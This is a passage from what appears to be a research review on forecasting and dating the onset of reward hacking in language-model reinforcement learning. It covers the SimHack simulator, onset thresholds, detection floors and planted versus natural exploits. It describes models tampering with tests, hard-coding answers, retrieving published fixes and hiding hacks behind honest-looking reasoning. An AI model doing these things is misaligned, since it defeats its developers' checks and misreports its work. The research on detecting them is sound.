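Now consider task B, which was not in the batch. Suppose the simulator has learned that, per unit of weight, hacks on A raise the log-odds of hacking on B by 1.2, and correct answers on A raise the log-odds of a correct answer on B by 0.2, both relative to "other". The log-odds on B then rise by 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.3 for hacking and by 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15 for a correct answer. These increases multiply the odds of hacking by e^0.3, or about 1.35, and the odds of a correct answer by e^0.15, or about 1.16.

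| Task B | Correct | Hack | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 18% | 2% | 80% |
| Ratio to "other" before | 0.225 | 0.025 | 1 |
| Ratio to "other" after | 0.261 | 0.034 | 1 |
| Probability after | 20.2% | 2.6% | 77.2% |

The last row comes from dividing each new ratio by their sum, 1.295. Hacking on task B has grown by about 30%, although the model never attempted it in this step.

Later updates also depend on how far the log-odds have already moved:

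change = AΔ + b

In this formula, Δ is the total shift so far, b is the new push from the batch, and A determines whether the earlier shift grows or fades. In the first step, Δ was 0 and b was 0.3, so the hacking log-odds rose by 0.3. If the next batch gives the same push and A is 0.1, they rise by 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.33. The actual simulator also averages over all the tasks in a batch, smooths the changes over several steps and scales them by the learning rate.

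Deng and colleagues fit the influences between tasks to the outcomes at each step of real runs. They keep the number of parameters manageable by giving each task one short list of numbers for its effect on other tasks and another for its susceptibility to them. Because the rollouts are random, repeated simulations of one recipe reach onset at different steps, and those steps form the forecast distribution.

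### How the forecasts compared with real runs

For the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of a single recipe with the 0.6-billion-parameter model. They then used it to forecast onset for eight recipes with the 4-billion-parameter model, running 100 simulations of each. They defined onset as the first step where half of rollouts were hacks. They also had ten real runs of each recipe, which they repeatedly split in half, using five to check SimHack's forecast and the other five as a rival forecast.

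| Measure | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Error in median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Loss at the 20th percentile | 0.079 | 0.083 |
| Rank correlation across recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |

If the median onset is step 100, an error of 11.3% is about 11 steps. A simulation can have a lower error than real runs of the same recipe because the median of five runs varies a lot by chance. This variation affects both sides of the real-run comparison but only one side of the simulator's. The large error of the real runs is evidence that onset depends partly on chance.

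Both methods had an error of exactly zero on one of the eight recipes, presumably because most of its runs never reached onset and Deng and colleagues recorded the last step instead. Without that recipe, SimHack's average error is still lower, at 12.9% versus 26.9% for the other method. SimHack had the smaller error on six of the remaining seven recipes.

SimHack's advantage nearly disappears at the 20th percentile, the step by which one run in five has reached onset. There it did better than the five real runs on four recipes and worse on three, under a loss that penalises a forecast that is too late four times as heavily as one that is too early. SimHack therefore predicts a typical run better than an unusually early one, but a cautious developer would care more about the 20th percentile than about the median.

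The ten small reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, while one run of the larger model took about 49. Leaving out the sampling done before training, the simulator would therefore take less compute than testing three recipes with one real run each. But that sampling requires about a million rollouts (1,024 on each of 992 problems), roughly twenty times as many as a 200-step run with 256 rollouts per step. Generating rollouts takes less compute than training on them, and the estimates can be reused for every recipe with the same starting model, so the method makes most sense for a developer with many recipes to compare.

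### Choosing the order of tasks

Deng and colleagues used SimHack to choose the order in which a model sees its training problems. They designed several orders by hand to delay hacking, simulated them, and trained real models on the four that looked best. They compared these four with a random order and with orders that put easy problems first, the most hack-prone problems first, or the most hack-prone last. Models trained on the selected orders took 96.6% more training steps on average to start hacking. Their accuracy before onset, counting only honest solutions, was 4.7% higher in relative terms.

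The delay is large, but it isn't clear how much of it is due to the simulator. The researchers had designed the candidates by hand to delay hacking, and they compared the winners with standard orders, not with the candidates SimHack had rejected. The simulator's predicted onsets had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the real ones across all eight orders, which is better evidence for its usefulness.

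Starting with easy problems, a common practice, led to earlier hacking than many of the alternatives. Wong and colleagues found that easier problems delay hacking, but they made the whole set easier, while an easy-first order leaves the hard problems for later. Deng and colleagues suggest that correct answers then become rare and offer little competition to hacks the model has already found.

The simulator can also identify problems from which hacking is especially likely to spread to other problems. In the environment with visible example tests, wrong programs that happened to pass the examples were fairly common at the start, while deliberate hard-coding was much rarer. Yet hard-coding eventually took over, and the three problems that SimHack ranked as most influential all had hard-coded answers or similar shortcuts. Removing only the most common kind of bad answer could therefore have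 left the more dangerous hard-coding in place.

### Where a forecast stops being useful

SimHack requires someone to know the loophole already. Every rollout in the reference runs needs a label, which Deng and colleagues could provide because they had the original tests and knew what each hack looked like. If a model finds a different exploit partway through training, the simulator can only classify it as "other".

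SimHack also needs familiar tasks, because it learns how particular problems influence one another and has no learned influences for a new problem until that problem appears in reference runs. Its forecasts may also be less reliable when the model changes. They carried over from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, but both models belong to the Qwen3 family. EleutherAI found that after fine-tuning on some exploits, GPT-OSS models used new ones much more readily, while Qwen models did so only when asked to hack. Influences learned from Qwen3 could therefore underestimate how fast hacking spreads in another family.

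A forecasting method must also be able to predict that hacking will never take over. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined test suites with naturally occurring gaps. In 12 to 14% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was wrong, so training rewarded only wrong programs in those groups. But the study detected no growth in exploitation over five seeds, although five are too few to rule it out. A forecaster who knew only that training rewarded wrong programs might have predicted a takeover.

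*PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) predicts the model that training on a new reward would produce. It combines the next-word probabilities of models already trained on other rewards, choosing the weights by scoring a small sample of answers under the new reward. This could give a developer a preview of a model that exploits the new reward. But the combination contains only changes that the existing models have learned, so it would probably miss a hack that none of them uses. It also gives no onset step, because it predicts the finished model and not the course of training.

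Deng and colleagues use no data from the target run, so two runs of the same recipe get the same forecast even if one starts hacking at step 70 and the other at step 150. Restarting the simulation from the behaviour observed at step 50 might help, but they don't test this.

Prime Intellect looked for a sign within individual runs. The variance of the secret reward peaked within two steps of the point where half of responses contained the word. For a reward that is either present or absent, the variance is h(1 − h), where h is the hack rate, so it is highest at 50% and its peak can't give advance warning of that point. To improve on the forecast, a live signal would have to show which repeats will hack early. Otherwise, a developer could use the forecast to choose a fixed step at which to inspect every run.

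## When does reward hacking begin?

Lead time is measured back from the onset of reward hacking, but researchers define onset differently. Two groups could therefore record the same alarm at the same step of the same run and disagree about whether it came early.

### The rules in use

The earliest possible onset is the first observed exploit. EleutherAI sorted its exploit types by the first checkpoint at which direct sampling found each one. For its predictions, it instead used an exploit rate of 10%, a threshold it calls arbitrary. Beigi and colleagues require a hack rate of 25% at two consecutive evaluations, and Deng and colleagues use the first step at which half of rollouts are hacks. Prime Intellect also uses 50%, but requires the rate to stay above it.

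Wong and colleagues say that a model is reward hacking once hacks outnumber correct answers, or once correct answers fall below half their original rate. The hack rate at onset therefore depends on how hard the tasks are. If 10% of answers are correct, onset comes just above a hack rate of 10%, but if 45% are correct, it comes just above 45%.

This may have affected their finding that easier problems delayed hacking by about 70 steps. The model's starting accuracy was 20% on the original mix and 49% on the easier one. If the log-odds of hacking grow by 0.08 per step, the hack rate takes about 17 steps to climb from 20% to 49%, so the rule could explain part of the delay, but probably not most of it.

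Other rules depend on the gold reward. One places onset at the gold reward's peak. Another places it at the point where the proxy and gold rewards have diverged by a set amount, and may also require a visible shortcut in the answers.

Research groups also disagree about what counts as a single hack. Beigi and colleagues count only programs that pass the flawed tests and almost completely fail the full tests. Deng and colleagues also count failed attempts to tamper with the tests, and correct solutions that come with a tampered test function. If a model starts rewriting tests before it gains anything from doing so, hacking begins earlier under the broader definition.

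### One run with four onsets

Suppose the hack rate at step t is

h(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.05(t − 200)))

Solving for t gives the step at which it reaches any rate p:

t = 200 + 20 ln[p / (1 − p)]

For p = 1%, the logarithm is about −4.6, so the step is 200 − 92 = 108. Suppose a precursor signal raises an alarm at step 150, when 7.6% of rollouts are hacks.

| Hack rate that defines onset | Onset step | Lead time of the alarm |
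|---|---|---|
| 1% | 108 | −42 |
| 5% | 141 | −9 |
| 25% | 178 | 28 |
| 50% | 200 | 50 |

For the same run and the same alarm, a paper would report 50 steps of warning if it used the 50% rule, but an alarm that came too late if it used the 5% rule.

The choice of onset threshold matters most when hacking grows slowly. If the log-odds of hacking grow by k per step, the hack rate takes 4.6/k steps to rise from 1% to 50%, which is 92 steps at k = 0.05. Prime Intellect's secret word "silver" went from appearing in almost no responses to appearing in half of them in about 20 steps, so the choice of threshold could shift its onset by only about 20 steps.

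In Prime Intellect's slowest run, which rewarded the word "Tuesday", whether hacking began depends on the rule used. At its starting rate of 0.16%, the word turns up about once every five steps, so the first-exploit rule would put onset within the first few steps. At step 100 the word was still in slightly less than half of stories, so hacking had not yet begun under the 50% rule. If the record stopped at step 100, an alarm at step 60 would count as false under that rule.

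The choice of onset can also turn a published lead into a lag. In Beigi and colleagues' experiment, the gold pass rate peaked near step 100, and the joint PRIME score crossed its threshold near step 124. If onset is defined as the gold peak, the reported lead of about 40 steps becomes a lag of about 24 steps.

A reasonable objection to using the gold peak in this case is that it may mark the point where the model began to neglect whatever the flawed tests didn't check, which is a milder problem than exploiting pytest. After the peak, and before hacking became frequent, a growing share of programs passed the flawed tests and some but not all of the complete suite. Beigi and colleagues don't count these programs as hacks.

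### Hacks too rare to see

A developer who samples n rollouts and finds no hacks can't conclude that the hack rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the rollouts are independent, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit on the rate, with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n for large n

| Rollouts sampled, with no hacks | Upper limit on the hack rate |
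|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 48 | 6% |
| 256 | 1.2% |
| 4,000 | 0.07% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

This is the detection floor. Because of it, when a developer first sees an exploit depends on the sample size as well as on the model. In the invented run above, a developer who checks 256 rollouts per step has an even chance of seeing a hack by step 27. With 1,024 rollouts per step and the same hack rates, the developer has an even chance by step 11. The timing also varies by luck, and with 256 rollouts per step, the first hack seen would fall between about step 4 and step 52 in nine runs out of ten.

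In about 4,000 attempts per checkpoint, EleutherAI's researchers found no cases of four late-appearing exploit types at step 15 and a rate of about 0.1% at step 25. But zero in 4,000 is compatible with a true rate of 0.07%, so these exploits may have been almost as common at step 15 as at step 25, when the researchers first detected them.

The floor is even higher if hacks cluster on certain tasks. In the extreme case, the model hacks a given task either every time or never, so a batch of 16 attempts at each of 16 tasks contains only 16 independent observations, and the upper limit rises from 1.2% to 17%.

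Low thresholds are also easy to cross by chance. Three hacks in a batch of 256 are enough to exceed 1%. In the invented run, the first such batch typically comes near step 89, about 19 steps before the true rate reaches 1%. Requiring two evaluations in a row above the threshold, as Beigi and colleagues do, makes chance crossings much rarer.

Higher thresholds give more precise dates because the hack rate is rising faster when it crosses them. A rough formula for the uncertainty in the crossing step is

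standard error ≈ 1 / (k √(n p(1 − p)))

With k = 0.05 and n = 256, this is about 13 steps at a threshold of 1%, 6 steps at 5%, and 3 steps at 25% or 50%.

### Evaluations that are far apart

If a developer evaluates the model every 20 steps, the recorded onset and the recorded alarm can each be up to 20 steps late. A true lead of 10 steps will then be recorded as either 0 or 20, with equal probability. A rule that requires hacking in two consecutive evaluations delays the recorded onset by another 20 steps if the researcher dates onset from the second one.

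Widely spaced evaluations are worst for a rule based on the gold peak, because nobody can recognise a peak until the score has fallen. In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) simulated a computing service that stops a training job after two consecutive declines in its held-out evaluation score. In the simulated hacking runs, the score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through training. Stopping early saved 24% of the planned computation when evaluations came every 5% of training, 10% at every 15%, and less than 1% at every 30%. Evaluations at 30%, 60% and 90% leave room for only one decline after the peak, so the second usually comes too late to save much computation.

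Zhang and colleagues designed their simulated scores to peak and then fall, but in real training the gold reward may never fall. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that an exploit can be present from the start, or can raise the proxy without making the work worse. In one case, a revised prompt raised the share of explanations that a judge model accepted from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying vocabulary that the judge favoured. The system's precision at finding defects did not change, so a rule based on the gold peak would find no onset.

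A rule based on the gap between proxy and gold reward would find an onset, but there can be a gap even when the proxy ranks the answers perfectly. For example, if the proxy gives every answer 0.1 more than the gold reward does, the gap is 0.1 from step 0. Wahi suggests also reporting how much the gap has grown since the start. That removes a constant offset, but the size of the gap still depends on the units of the proxy.

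### CHERRL: a planted bias and twelve onset rules

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a training environment called CHERRL in which they control the gap. A judge model scores each answer against a rubric, and this clean score serves as the gold reward. A second judge looks for one planted feature and adds a bonus if it finds it:

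proxy = clean score + αb

Here b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise, and α is 0.5 in the main experiments. The planted features were certain words, a polite or well-wishing tone, praise for the answer itself, and a fixed format. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two datasets, VerInstruct for instruction following and HealthBench for medical questions. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs.

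Wang and colleagues date the onset of reward hacking by computing two quantities at each step and averaging each over five steps. The first is the average gap between the proxy and clean scores, and the second is the share of answers with a proxy score of at least 0.99 that contain the shortcut. Onset is the first step at which both averages have reached their thresholds.

No single pair of thresholds is obviously right, so the researchers fixed three for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four for the shortcut (15, 20, 25 and 30%), and applied all 12 combinations to every run. The reference step is the most frequent result, with ties going to the earlier step. The interval runs from the earliest result to the latest.

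| Run | Reference step | Interval | Width in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, words | 91 | 91–95 | 4 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 6 |
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 68–79 | 11 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 14 |
| VerInstruct, words | 116 | 115–161 | 46 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 301–443 | 142 |

In four of the six runs, onset is sharp, and all 12 rules date it to within 14 steps of each other. A 40-step lead under one rule would therefore be about as long under any other. In the format run, a 40-step lead under one rule could be a 100-step lag under another.

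In five of the six runs, the reference step is the earliest of the 12 results, and in the sixth it is one step later than the earliest. A detector that picks the middle of an interval will therefore look late if it is compared only with the reference step.

Each answer earns either the full bonus of 0.5 or nothing, so an average gap of 0.08 means that 16% of answers earned it, and a gap of 0.12 means that 24% did. The gap thresholds are therefore equivalent to hack-rate thresholds. They seem to cause most of the spread in onset steps in the format run. The shortcut was in 20% of answers by step 171 and in 30% by step 311, so the shortcut thresholds alone can't explain an onset as late as step 443. A rule that used only a 20% shortcut share would have placed onset about 130 steps before the reference step.

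Wang and colleagues repeated the format run with different bonuses, and the results suggest that Wahi's concern about units matters in practice. The reference step was 316 with a bonus of 0.3, 301 with 0.5 and 262 with 1.0, although the shortcut reached 30% of answers at step 311 or 312 in all three runs. Unchanged gap thresholds would explain the different reference steps, because a gap of 0.08 means that 27% of answers earned the bonus when it was 0.3, but only 8% when it was 1.0.

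Wang and colleagues also tried to explain why onset ranged from step 68 to step 478. They measured how strongly each feature was associated with good answers over the first 60 steps. Across the six runs, features with a stronger association generally took off earlier, perhaps because training reinforced them along with the good answers. The repeated runs support this explanation less. They included the VerInstruct format feature and the HealthBench words feature at three bonus sizes, and measuring the association over either 30 or 60 steps gives six comparisons between the two. In five of them, the feature with the stronger association took off later.

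### What the audit tested

Five of the paper's authors checked whether people can agree on when a shortcut is visible. They rated 120 answers from four of the runs, with ten from before onset, ten from around it and ten from after it in each run. They gave a 0 if the shortcut was absent, a 1 if it was weak or occasional, and a 2 if it dominated the answer. They saw the prompt, the answer and a definition of the shortcut, but not the training step, the reward or one another's ratings.

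All five raters gave the same rating to 85 of the 120 answers, and at least four agreed on 101. Of the 35 answers with any disagreement, 34 received only neighbouring ratings. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.897, where 1 means perfect agreement and about 0 means agreement no better than chance.

This is good evidence that trained raters can recognise these shortcuts consistently. It is weaker evidence for the onset dates, because Wang and colleagues report how well the raters agreed but not whether the ratings rose at the reference step. The raters also knew which shortcut to look for, which made their task easier than reading logs from an ordinary run.

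Two authors separately compared the clean judge's scores with their own at 24 sampled steps and found an average difference of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. This difference is about as large as the gap thresholds, but it doesn't affect the gap because the clean score appears in both rewards and cancels out. It would affect a rule based on the peak of the clean score.

### An agent that dates onset from the logs

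Wang and colleagues used the six hacking runs to test detectors, including their own Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA). RHDA is a language model with tools for reading and analysing a training log. It has access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and proxy scores, but not the clean scores or the bonuses. It usually compares early answers with late ones, identifies a possible shortcut, measures how often the shortcut appears, and then searches more closely around the step where the shortcut began to spread.

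The agent reads the log after training, so it estimates when hacking began rather than raising an alarm. If it names step 383, it may have needed answers from much later steps. The comparison therefore measures how well a detector can date the onset afterwards, but doesn't measure lead time.

The other detectors were two fixed monitors and Claude Code, a general coding agent, which was run on four different models. The monitors read answers and their written reasoning at 16 evenly spaced steps. The table adds up each detector's errors over the runs in which it found hacking.

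| Detector | Total distance from reference steps | Total distance outside intervals | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RHDA, Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 11 | 0 |
| RHDA, Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 80 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet | 269 | 86 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Opus | 274 | 224 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Haiku | 420 | 329 | 0 |
| Fixed monitor | 217 | 172 | 3 |
| Fixed monitor with proxy scores | 300 | 255 | 3 |

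The format run accounts for 82 of the 120 steps of total error made by the best detector, RHDA with Qwen3.5-plus. The detector placed onset at step 383, while the reference step is 301. The 12 rules place onset between step 301 (the loosest) and step 443 (the strictest), so the detector was anywhere from 82 steps late to 60 steps early, depending on the rule. An alarm raised at step 383 during training would likewise have had a lead time between −82 and 60 steps.

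Whether onset is defined as a point or an interval also affects how the detectors compare. Claude Code's total distance from the reference steps was almost the same with Sonnet as with Opus. In the format run, Sonnet chose step 437, which is inside the interval, while Opus chose step 121, which is 180 steps before it. Measured against the intervals, Sonnet's total error is less than half of Opus's.

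Both fixed monitors missed all three HealthBench runs. They read only three answers at each sampled step, and three clean answers are compatible with a hack rate as high as 63%. But small samples probably don't fully explain the misses, since the shortcuts became common later in training. Many shortcuts were also hard to recognise in a single answer. For example, a medical answer that ends by telling the patient to "feel free" to ask more questions looks polite, and the change is obvious only when compared with earlier answers. Showing the monitor the proxy score did not help it find the missed runs.

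The fixed monitors were also inconsistent. In repeated trials on four of the runs, the dates from the monitor without scores had a standard deviation of roughly 160 steps, compared with about 8 for RHDA with Qwen3.5-plus.

RHDA's advantage may be smaller on unfamiliar hacks, because its tools include checks for the signatures of known shortcuts, which the Claude Code agents did not have. The test was also small, with only six runs. Even with these tools, an agent can confuse the point where a shortcut becomes obvious with the point where it starts. In a development run with another model, RHDA mostly compared the first and last checkpoints of the VerInstruct words run and placed onset at step 631, the end of training, while the reference step was 116.

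### One rule or several

Researchers could report lead time under several onset rules fixed before they look at the signal, such as hack rates of 5, 25 and 50%, and the gold peak where a gold reward exists. They would also need to report how many rollouts they checked and how far apart the evaluations were. An alarm that precedes onset under every rule is early by any ordinary standard. An alarm that precedes it only under the 25% and 50% rules, like the one at step 150 in the invented run, warns that hacking will become common, but not that it is about to start. That warning could still be useful to a developer who is willing to keep a model that hacks 7.6% of the time.

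There is a good case for using a single onset rule. A researcher with four lead times can put the best one in the abstract, and two papers that emphasise different rules are hard to compare. Four lead times from the same run are also not independent evidence, because they all come from one hack-rate curve. Forecasting methods such as the one from Deng and colleagues need one target to predict. With the 25% or 50% rule, ordinary batches of rollouts are also enough to date onset to within a few steps.

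These are reasons to name one main rule in advance and still report the others, which take almost no extra work once the hack rates are known. The main rule should match the decision the alarm is meant to support. A developer who would discard any model that hacks 5% of the time gains nothing from a long lead before the hack rate reaches 50%. If researchers publish the hack rate at every evaluation and the step at which the alarm fired, readers can calculate the lead for whatever hack rate they would accept.

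## Do planted exploits give a valid ground truth?

Any onset rule that uses the hack rate requires counting hacks. In ordinary training nobody knows beforehand what the hacks will look like, so researchers usually plant an exploit. They then know which behaviour to count when dating onset, and can repeat the run with the loophole closed. But natural exploits may emerge differently, so a signal that works on planted ones could fail in ordinary training.

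### How the environments differ

In Wong and colleagues' coding environment, a solution counts as a hack if it passes the model's own run_tests() but fails the real tests. The training prompt always calls this function run_tests(), but the evaluation prompts use other names, so a model that had only memorised the name would not hack during evaluation.

In their medical environment, each patient's question ends with a suggested diagnosis, which is wrong half the time. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches a physician's answer and 0.5 if it agrees with the patient's wrong suggestion instead. A language model judges the match, and people agreed with its verdict in 96% of 50 blind checks. The answering model already agrees with some wrong suggestions before training, so training strengthens an existing habit and no training step can be marked as the first hack.

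In the biography environment, Wong and colleagues gave detail twice the weight of correctness or quality in the reward and put no loophole in the prompt. The model learned to pad its biographies with invented dates, names and places. Its detail score rose from 0.30 to 0.96 while its correctness fell from 0.23 to 0.11. A biography counts as a hack if its correctness is below 0.20 and its detail is above 0.70. The total score with equal weights, which Wong and colleagues use to measure performance, still rose from 0.96 to 1.46. If that total were the gold reward, a rule that looks for a fall in the gold reward could miss the hacking.

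Labels are more exact in Countdown-Code, the puzzle that Khalifa and colleagues built, because a program can check the arithmetic and every hack requires a change to a file. EleutherAI instead measures hacking as the gap between the rewards from its vulnerable and secure graders. In its reinforcement learning runs, many of the supposed hacks were honest but faulty programs that passed because the vulnerable grader had too few tests. Planting an exploit therefore doesn't guarantee that researchers count only uses of that exploit.

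| Environment | Models | What makes the hack possible | Hacking observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Qwen3-4B | The model can replace the tests | All ten runs |
| Medical chat | Qwen3-4B | Half credit for agreeing with a wrong suggestion | About 23 points above the rate with the loophole closed |
| Biography | Qwen3-4B | Detail counts double | At least 86% of biographies after 200 steps |
| Countdown-Code | Eight small models | The model can edit the problem or the checking file | Two models unaided; several others after fine-tuning on data with 1.2% hacks |
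| EleutherAI's library | Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS | 26 types of flawed grader, with a hint in each problem | Little in reinforcement learning; 61% after supervised fine-tuning |

Other teams have also seen small models find the coding hack. Deng and colleagues saw similar hacks in Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, and Wu and Tang saw them in Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B. Neither team checked whether the PRIME score or reasoning interpolation predicts the hack.

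### Hacks that a model never tries

A hack is *reachable* if the model tries it often enough for training to reinforce it. A run of 400 steps with 256 rollouts per step has 102,400 rollouts, which gives a hack these chances of turning up:

| Probability per rollout | Expected tries in the run | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 102 | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 64% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
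| 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.01 | 1% |

One try is rarely enough for an exploit to take hold. In the main runs of Lyu and colleagues, the exploits that took hold had each been rewarded between 234 and 804 times beforehand.

Reachability may explain why EleutherAI had trouble producing hacking with reinforcement learning. Its 26 exploit types were spread over about 750 problems, so a trick learned on one problem works on only about 30 on average. In Wong and colleagues' coding environment, the same trick works on all 992. EleutherAI varied the number of attempts per problem, the mix of exploits and the training settings. In the run it shows as an example, the gap between the two graders' rewards grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. Telling the models to look for exploits helped, but EleutherAI considered that too unrealistic.

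Researchers often make a hack easier to find by describing it in the prompt, training the model on documents about it, or including example hacks in earlier training. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., November 2025) used the first two methods on Claude models trained in Anthropic's production coding environments. The tasks were therefore realistic, but the researchers supplied the knowledge of the exploits. Models that learned to hack went on to cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety-related code in unrelated tests.

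Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with open models. When the system prompt described the exploits and asked the models not to use them, all four models learned to hack under most settings. With documents alone, only the Olmo models learned to hack, and only after the researchers encouraged exploration, partly by increasing the number of rollouts per task. In other runs, a configuration error combined the documents with the prompt, and the GPT-OSS models learned to hack too. Whether a GPT-OSS run became a hacking run or a clean one therefore depended on whether the researchers used the prompt, the documents or both.

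A developer whose training includes hundreds of millions of rollouts may come across an exploit with a probability of one in a million, but a small laboratory probably won't. These aids raise the probability so that the laboratory can study what happens after a model finds the exploit. But a precursor signal is supposed to change while the hack is still rare, and the aids shorten or remove that stage.

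### Whether the aid creates the signal

Lyu and colleagues' experiment shows how strongly an aid can affect timing. Their judges already accepted some worthless answers, so the researchers planted only the tendency to give them, putting each kind of worthless answer into 0.3, 1.2 or 4% of the fine-tuning examples. This dose largely determined when hacking began, because the time to onset was roughly inversely proportional to the expected number of rewarded hacks per step at the start. A lead time measured at one dose may therefore be quite different at another.

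An aid may also influence which hack emerges. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-3B learned to hack without any examples, and it always did so by changing the target number to match an expression it could compute. Qwen2.5-7B first learned from solutions written by the stronger model o4-mini, and almost all of its hacks disabled the check instead. The two models also differ in size, so the examples may not be the only cause of the difference. Whatever the cause, a detector built for one of these hacks could easily miss the other.

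Those examples got into the training data by accident. The stronger model sometimes cheated when it couldn't solve a puzzle, and Khalifa and colleagues kept every solution that passed the proxy check, as developers commonly do. When they removed the cheating solutions and repeated the reinforcement learning, hacking stayed near zero. Supplying example hacks is therefore fairly realistic, since any laboratory that trains on another model's output could include some by accident.

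Synthetic documents can produce a misleading signal before reinforcement learning begins. In Golechha and colleagues' replication, the documents alone made Olmo-32B and GPT-OSS-120B give more misaligned answers, although MacDiarmid and colleagues had reported no such effect. GPT-OSS-120B never learned to hack from documents alone, so an alarm triggered at step 0 by its rise in misaligned answers would have been false. Hu, Wright and colleagues found in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* that documents that discussed hacking without demonstrating it could make a model hack more or less, depending on what they said.

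Training settings can also remove a signal. When Golechha and colleagues penalized divergence from the starting model more strongly, their Olmo models more often hacked while describing an honest attempt in their written reasoning. An alarm based on this reasoning might work in one run and fail in another with the same exploit. The researchers made only a few such comparisons and did not repeat them with different seeds.

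Beigi and colleagues' PRIME experiment avoids most of these problems, because their model received no hints, documents or example hacks. But the experiment used the same three exploits as MacDiarmid and colleagues, so much of the evidence in this field comes from very few exploits.

### What planted exploits may leave out

A planted exploit is usually a single trick that works on almost every task. Each success reinforces the same behaviour, so the model's knowledge of the trick, or an activation direction associated with it, can grow steadily. A natural hack may depend on a flaw in one task, and a model that exploits a different flaw each time might show no such build-up. Golechha and colleagues suspect that a model with only three hacks available memorises them, whereas a more varied set could teach it to seek reward in general. A signal that tracks one memorised trick might not respond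 to general reward-seeking.

Researchers who plant an exploit know what to look for when they design the signal. Beigi and colleagues, for example, questioned their model about programs that contained the known exploits. A developer who doesn't know the exploit couldn't prepare those programs.

Most planted hacks are also obvious. Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge that theirs are overt and happen in a single turn, while an agent on a long task could spread a hack over many steps. Subtle hacks are harder to study because models may not learn them, as in the arithmetic experiment, where a disguised hack never emerged.

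Some of these differences can make planted exploits harder to predict. An obvious trick that works everywhere can take over within a few steps, leaving little time for a warning. A natural hack that requires several discoveries could take longer and leave more signs. A signal that fails on a planted exploit might therefore still work on a slower natural one, though its supporters would have to show that.

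### Unfamiliar exploits and several loopholes

One way to answer the objection is to test the model on exploits it has never trained on. EleutherAI fine-tuned models on 13 types of exploit and tested them on another 13. When the prompt asked for hacks, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS-20b each used about 35% of the new exploits. Without that request, GPT-OSS-20b still used about 25%, while Qwen used fewer than 5%. Learning to hack can therefore carry over to new exploits, but how far depends on the model.

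Khalifa and colleagues found that cheating transferred to a different task. After training on the number puzzle, their models attempted problems from HumanEval, a standard coding benchmark, with some of the tests visible. Of the solutions that passed the visible tests, 38% cheated for Qwen2.5-7B and 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, compared with 3% and 4% before any training. The models had learned to disable or mislead the checker in the puzzle, but on HumanEval they hard-coded the visible answers, which suggests that they learned something more general than one trick. However, a language model labelled the cheating, and its agreement with human reviewers ranged from moderate to substantial.

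These experiments show that hacking behaviour can transfer, which gives some hope that precursors will too, but they don't show that precursors do. A direct test would fix a signal and its threshold on one family of exploits, then measure the signal's lead time in reinforcement learning runs where only other families are available.

Another answer is to leave several loopholes open. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) uses 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. A model can get around them by ending the program before the tests run or by hard-coding the expected outputs. Labelling is easy because any solution that passes the incorrect tests is almost certainly a hack. But honest solutions get no reward, so they can't compete with hacks as they do in ordinary training. The system prompt also hints at both hacks.

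A run with several loopholes can have several onsets. In six of their runs, Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on just two kinds of worthless answer. In three of those runs, one kind took hold first, then the other started to spread 10, 20 or 130 steps after it and later replaced it. An alarm between the two onsets would be late for one exploit and early for the other, so a single lead time for the run could be misleading.

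### Hacks that nobody planted

Several reports describe accidental hacks in the training of coding agents, which edit files and run commands to repair real software. The usual flaw is that the agent can find the published fix. In an experiment from the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), Qwen3-32B looked through a project's history for changes made after the bug report. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes a model that copied finished code from a leftover build folder. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a model downloaded the latest version of a plotting library and read the repaired file. The developers then had another agent search their environments for exploits, and it found many that had never appeared in training.

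Accidental hacks can also end up in public training data. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 5,016 rewarded attempts from the SWE-smith dataset and, using language models as judges, confirmed 324 (6.5%) as hacks.

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) gives the most detailed account of natural hacking. The team had already removed some known leaks from its environments when it compared the test pass rates of Qwen-Turbo attempts that included various suspicious behaviours.

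| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100% | 60.0% |
| Tampering with the evaluation software | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Retrieving the published solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |

Many planted exploits involve tampering with tests. Here, attempts that tampered with the evaluation software passed less often than average, while those that retrieved the solution passed more often. This suggests that the most successful natural hack can be very different from the usual planted one, although it doesn't prove that tampering was useless, since agents may tamper mostly when they're stuck on a hard problem. Retrieving the solution is also less distinctive than tampering, because an agent looking up a fix does much the same things as one looking up documentation.

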